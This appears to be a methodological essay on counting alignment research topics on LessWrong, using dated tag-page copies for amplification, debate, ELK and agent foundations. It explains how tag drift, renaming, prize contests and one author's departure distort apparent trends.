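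Outside research treats the forums as one venue among several. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four ways in which ideas develop and spread in the field: online community-building (which includes web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* calls LessWrong "one of many 'hubs'" in a wider culture interested in rapidly advancing AI. Neither study measures what share of alignment research the forums contain.

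The funder's surveys don't measure that either. A researcher who discovered alignment on LessWrong in 2019, joined an AI company and never wrote a post would count in the surveys as evidence of the site's influence, but their research would be missing from the forum's statistics.

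## Which alignment topics rose or fell, and what a fall shows

Nobody seems to maintain a public series of yearly post counts for alignment topics. Lightcone Infrastructure's tag list gives only running totals, which usually keep growing even as interest in a topic fades. To see whether a topic fell, an analyst has to sort the posts on its tag page by publication date.

### Yearly counts for four tags

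Dated lists are available for four alignment topics:

- Iterated amplification is a plan, developed mainly by Paul Christiano, for reaching powerful AI in safe steps. People start with a weak AI system that is aligned, use it to help build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned, and repeat.
- In debate, AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. The hope is that the judge can reach the right answer without being an expert.
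- Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A model that predicts camera footage may know that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the footage looks fine.
- Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

The counts below come from stored copies of the LessWrong tag pages *Iterated Amplification* (February 2026), *Debate (AI safety technique)* (April), *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June) and *Agent Foundations* (22 September). Each post counts toward the year it was published, even if it was tagged much later.

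| Year | Amplification | Debate | ELK | Agent foundations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 15 | 56 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 39 |
| 2024 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| 2025 | 1 | 36 | 14 | 88 |
| 2026, up to the date of the copy | 0 | 9 | 5 | 103 |
| Total | 62 | 113 | 109 | 280 |

Amplification had the clearest fall, from 21 of LessWrong's 1,703 posts in 2018 (1.2%) to one of 4,826 in 2024 (0.02%). Its share of AI posts must have fallen even further, because AI took up much more of the site by 2024.

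Agent foundations rose most steeply, but many of its recent posts received almost no votes. Of the 103 posts from 2026, 47 have a score of 2 or less, compared with 18 of the 88 from 2025 and none of the 29 from 2024. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 142 posts, 61% more than 2025. Posts with a score of at least 3 would increase from 70 to about 77, or 10%. The newest posts have had less time to collect votes, but posts from January and February with a score of 1 are unlikely to gain many now.

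A small topic's average can also be misleading. Agent foundations averages about 30 posts a year over the age of the field, but more than two thirds of the listed posts are from 2025 and 2026.

The totals don't match the dated lists either. Lightcone's list gave agent foundations 345 posts in August 2026, but the tag page had 280 a month later. The higher count probably includes posts that readers can't see, such as ones that authors have deleted or turned back into drafts. Subtracting an old dated list's count from a new total would therefore probably overstate the number of new posts.

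### Topics without a yearly series

The interpretability tag had 1,493 posts in August 2026, far more than any of these four topics, but no comparable yearly count is available. The narrower tag for sparse autoencoders had 211 posts, nearly twice as many as the debate page lists.

Emergent misalignment certainly grew as a topic in 2025 and 2026, because the paper that introduced it came out in February 2025. Nearly all of the tag's 14 posts must date from those two years, though the tag surely misses some of the writing on the topic.

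AI welfare, the question of how society should treat AI systems that might have interests of their own, may have grown much more. LessWrong's *AI Rights / Welfare* tag had 153 posts in August 2026, but some are from 2022 and 2023, and the total doesn't show how many came later. Related posts may also be under AI Sentience (131 posts) or AI Consciousness (21).

Tree of Tags, a free tool for browsing the forums by topic, gives another set of counts. It splits a forum's posts into two groups of related tags, keeps splitting each group in two until a branch covers only one or a few tags, and shows the number of posts in each branch. Readers can rank the posts by karma or as if everyone's votes had the same weight. Comparing the two rankings shows how much long-standing users affect the karma ranking.

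A snapshot of a tree that groups posts by tag, from about 20 December 2022, has 26 posts on its amplification branch and 23 on its debate branch. The tag pages now list 57 and 47 posts from before that date. Part of the difference may come from later tagging. The snapshot may also cover only the Alignment Forum, the smaller site, because the tool has separate trees for it and LessWrong. The tree also seems to put each post on only one branch. For example, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* has both tags but was on the amplification branch. In another tree, debate shared a branch of 28 posts with three other tags.

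The tool's counts therefore depend on how it divides the forum, and they include no yearly figures. It is more useful for finding neighbouring tags that might also contain posts on a topic.

### Four premises behind a claim of decline

Suppose an analyst sees that a tag's yearly count has halved and concludes that the topic has lost attention among alignment researchers. The argument needs four premises:

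1. The tag follows the topic, so the same kinds of posts get it every year.
2. The totals are comparable across years, with no unusual event behind one of them.
3. Posting follows attention, so people post less because they think about the topic less.
4. The forum represents the field, so researchers who don't post there have changed in the same way.

Someone who is 80% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If any premise is false, the count is not much evidence that attention fell, though it may have fallen anyway.

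### A topic that changes its name

Debate and amplification are useful test cases for whether tags follow topics, because researchers increasingly discuss both under the name "scalable oversight". Judging by title, 48 of the 113 posts on the debate page are about debate as an alignment technique. None of the 33 from 2018 to 2023 has "scalable oversight" in its title, but 5 of the 15 from 2024 to 2026 do, including *Prover-Estimator Debate: A New Scalable Oversight Protocol*. Users still gave these five posts the debate tag. If they had used only the Scalable Oversight tag, debate would have appeared to decline.

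Amplification may have lost posts in this way. One of its last posts, from 2023, was an introduction to "task decomposition for scalable oversight", which describes the same basic idea of breaking a hard problem into parts that weaker systems can handle. But the Scalable Oversight tag has only 59 posts, several of them probably about debate, so it can't contain enough amplification posts for the topic to have kept pace with the site. The 245 posts under AI-Assisted Alignment could include more, but someone would have to read them to find out.

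The size of the fall also depends on what counts as amplification. A comment on LessWrong's debate page first describes debate as a way to provide a good training signal, then corrects this to "a technique for iterated amplification". If debate is a kind of amplification, posts on debate belong in both counts. Combining the two topics and counting each post once gives 24 posts in 2018, 17 in 2020, 12 in 2022, and 8 in each year from 2023 to 2025. By this count, the topic shrank by two thirds instead of almost disappearing.

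The Agent Foundations tag page lists no posts from 2019 and 88 from 2025. Kirchner's team found that the field began with theoretical work of this kind and that much of it appeared on the Alignment Forum, so many early posts are presumably under older or narrower tags, such as Decision Theory (590 posts), Logical Uncertainty (84) or Embedded Agency (150). The rise is therefore partly due to people starting to use the broader tag. An analyst could combine all these tags and count each post once, but would also have to remove the many decision theory posts that have nothing to do with AI.

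When a topic gets a new name, tag counts are distorted less if the tag is renamed too. EA Forum's *AI interpretability* cites the Alignment Forum's interpretability tag under its 2020 name, "Transparency / Interpretability (ML & AI)". Renaming the tag didn't affect its count, but a search for the word "transparency" would show a decline if authors also stopped using the word.

### A prize that fills one year

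Posts on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) fell from 56 to 20 after 2022. The fall may partly reflect the end of a prize contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that posed the problem, ran in January and February 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, split between 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

The tag had 24 posts in the first quarter of 2022, including announcements from ARC and discussions of the contest. It had 9 in each of the next two quarters and 14 in the fourth. An analyst who compared only the first two quarters would report a fall of more than 60% immediately after the contest money ran out.

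The contest explains only part of the decline. The last three quarters of 2022 had 32 posts, a rate of about 43 a year, so the 20 posts in 2023 were still a drop of more than half. Leaving out the contest quarter is a rough correction, because people would have written some of that quarter's posts without a prize.

The burst also shows that the forum may record only a small share of the work on a topic. Even if all 24 posts had been contest entries, they would have been only 12% of the 197 proposals. In an early round, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. When it announced the winners on 26 January, the tag had eight posts, at least four of them ARC's own. The post count therefore greatly understated how much work people did during the contest, and it also exaggerated the change in interest afterwards.

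The rise in the last quarter has a different cause. Between 14 and 27 December, four posts discussed *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper on identifying which answers a model represents as true without using labelled answers. At least six of the 20 posts from 2023 mention the paper or its method in their titles. The tag had partly moved from ARC's theoretical problem to an experimental technique, so a chart of posts on either subject alone would look different.

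### A main author who stops posting

Christiano wrote 17 of the 35 amplification posts from 2018 and 2019. Almost all of those 17 appeared within about three months, because Christiano's series *Iterated Amplification* published a new post every two or three days on average. Part of the peak consists of older writing that Christiano republished in those years, such as the 2016 essay on prosaic alignment.

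An earlier copy of LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, from April 2024, includes the names of co-authors. It shows that Christiano co-wrote one more post, in February 2020, and none after that. Removing all of these posts changes the trend:

| Year | All amplification posts | Without Christiano |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 21 | 13 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 |
| 2020 | 9 | 8 |
| 2021 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 |
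| 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |

The total number of posts halved between 2019 and 2022 because one person finished a series. Everyone else wrote slightly more in 2022 than in 2019. The later fall, from 7 posts to 1, happened entirely among these other authors, so it is much better evidence that interest was fading.

Excluding a main author's posts from the count doesn't remove that person's influence on it. Five of the 13 other posts from 2018 mention Christiano in the title, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* and Vaniver's *My confusions with Paul's Agenda*. When an author stops publishing proposals, critics also have less to respond to, so the total can fall by more than the drop in the author's own posts.

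Christiano, the leading researcher on amplification, had moved to a different alignment problem, though the amplification count alone could make it look as if Christiano had left the field. The ELK page lists six posts under Christiano's name alone from 31 December 2021 to 27 December 2022. It lists none by Christiano after that, which may have contributed to ELK's decline from 2023.

### Researchers who write papers instead

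Interpretability is the best test of whether the forum represents the field, because researchers can easily publish this work elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has more than two dozen authors from at least 15 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour), Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. The paper adds one post to the interpretability count if an author posts a summary on LessWrong, and none otherwise.

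A shift from posts to papers could therefore make interpretability seem to decline, but it is hard to tell whether this has happened without yearly counts. One joint paper doesn't show that its authors have left the forum, and at least one of them, Neel Nanda, still writes popular posts there. The 50 LessWrong posts from 2025 with the most karma include Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* and *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which links to research on Anthropic's website.

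By contrast, no post with a title about amplification, debate or ELK is on that list or in LessWrong's top 50 for the first five months of 2026. Lists of top posts favour posts with broad appeal over technical ones, so this is only weak evidence about specialists' interests.

To detect a shift from posts to papers, an analyst needs to track what the same people publish in both formats. If their interpretability posts fell while their interpretability papers increased, the work has probably moved to papers. If both fell and they were now publishing on something else, that would be much stronger evidence that interpretability had lost attention. The collection of papers has to be equally complete for every year, because uneven coverage can create a false decline, as happened to Kirchner's team.

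### Checking a trend: debate in 2024 and 2025

The same checks apply to a topic that seems to be rising. The number of posts tagged Debate tripled, from 12 in 2024 to 36 in 2025. The following six steps show that the topic probably didn't grow nearly that much.

Saving the list of tagged posts on a fixed date lets others reproduce a count even if the page changes. The debate figures come from the April 2026 copy, so both years were complete, but counts for complete years can still change. LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* log from late 2024 includes two posts from that year that are missing from the 2026 copy. One of them, on whether GPT-3.5 can judge debates between more capable models, was clearly on topic. Perhaps someone removed the tag or the author withdrew the post. The amplification list was more stable, and its 2024 and 2026 copies contain the same 60 posts from before 2024.

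**2. Relabeling a random sample by hand gives an estimate of a tag's precision.** Here the two years have only 48 posts, so it is easy to check all of them. Judging by title, 7 of the 12 posts from 2024 and 7 of the 36 from 2025 are about debate as an alignment technique. Each count includes one post whose title mentions scalable oversight instead of debate. The tag's precision therefore fell from 58% to 19%, and off-topic posts account for the entire increase in tagged posts.

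The other posts from 2025 include three by one author on sparse autoencoders, a request for feedback on a health risk score, and *EchoSeed: GlyphChains, Collapse Laws, and a Framework for Bearing Consequences*. Many seem to be part of the wave of amateur AI theories posted to the site that year. Of the 36 posts, 22 have at most 1 point, the amount a newcomer's own vote gives a post. Excluding those 22 would remove most of the off-topic posts, but also one about debate.

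This check works better with full posts than with titles, and ideally two people would label the posts independently. It also needs a sample of posts without the tag, to see whether the tag's coverage changed.

The third step is to calculate each topic's share of alignment posts. The number of alignment posts in each year isn't published, but anyone can download the number of AI posts, which is a reasonable substitute. If AI posts grew by 20% from 2024 to 2025, debate's share of them would have fallen by a sixth, even with 7 posts in both years.

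**4. Count distinct authors.** The debate page names the author only when a post has just one. Three on-topic posts from 2024 and five from 2025 have a named author, and all eight names are different. The other on-topic posts have at least two authors each, and the analyst would have to look up their names separately. As far as the list shows, debate doesn't depend on one prolific writer the way amplification did.

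**5. Programme posts and links.** In each year, two of the seven on-topic posts link to a paper or another website, which leaves five. Two of the five from 2024 are progress reports from a debate project at New York University. Titles don't reliably show whether a post came from a fellowship or training programme, so an analyst would have to read the introductions or check the authors against participant lists.

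| Posts with the debate tag | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 12 | 36 |
| With at least 2 points | 11 | 14 |
| About debate, judging by title | 7 | 7 |
| About debate, excluding links | 5 | 5 |

Seven posts a year are too few to show whether interest changed. Allowing for chance variation in each year's count, the underlying rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 3.3 times the rate in 2024. The data give no good reason to think that debate grew.

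**6. Comparison with an outside source**

Arb Research's survey estimates how many people work full-time on each research agenda, which is a closer measure of attention than a post count. But its estimates are broad. For example, its page on *Other interpretability*, a category for work that doesn't fit its main interpretability groups, gives a range of 30 to 60 people, so the number could grow by half without leaving that range. The survey also draws many of its links from the forums, so it isn't fully independent of them.

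For debate, an arXiv search would be a better comparison. The analyst could apply the same definition to papers from 2024 and 2025 and check by hand whether they are on topic. If the number of papers doubled while forum posts stayed at seven, the field would have grown without that growth appearing on the forum. If the number of papers also stayed level, the tripling would be much more likely to have come only from the tag.
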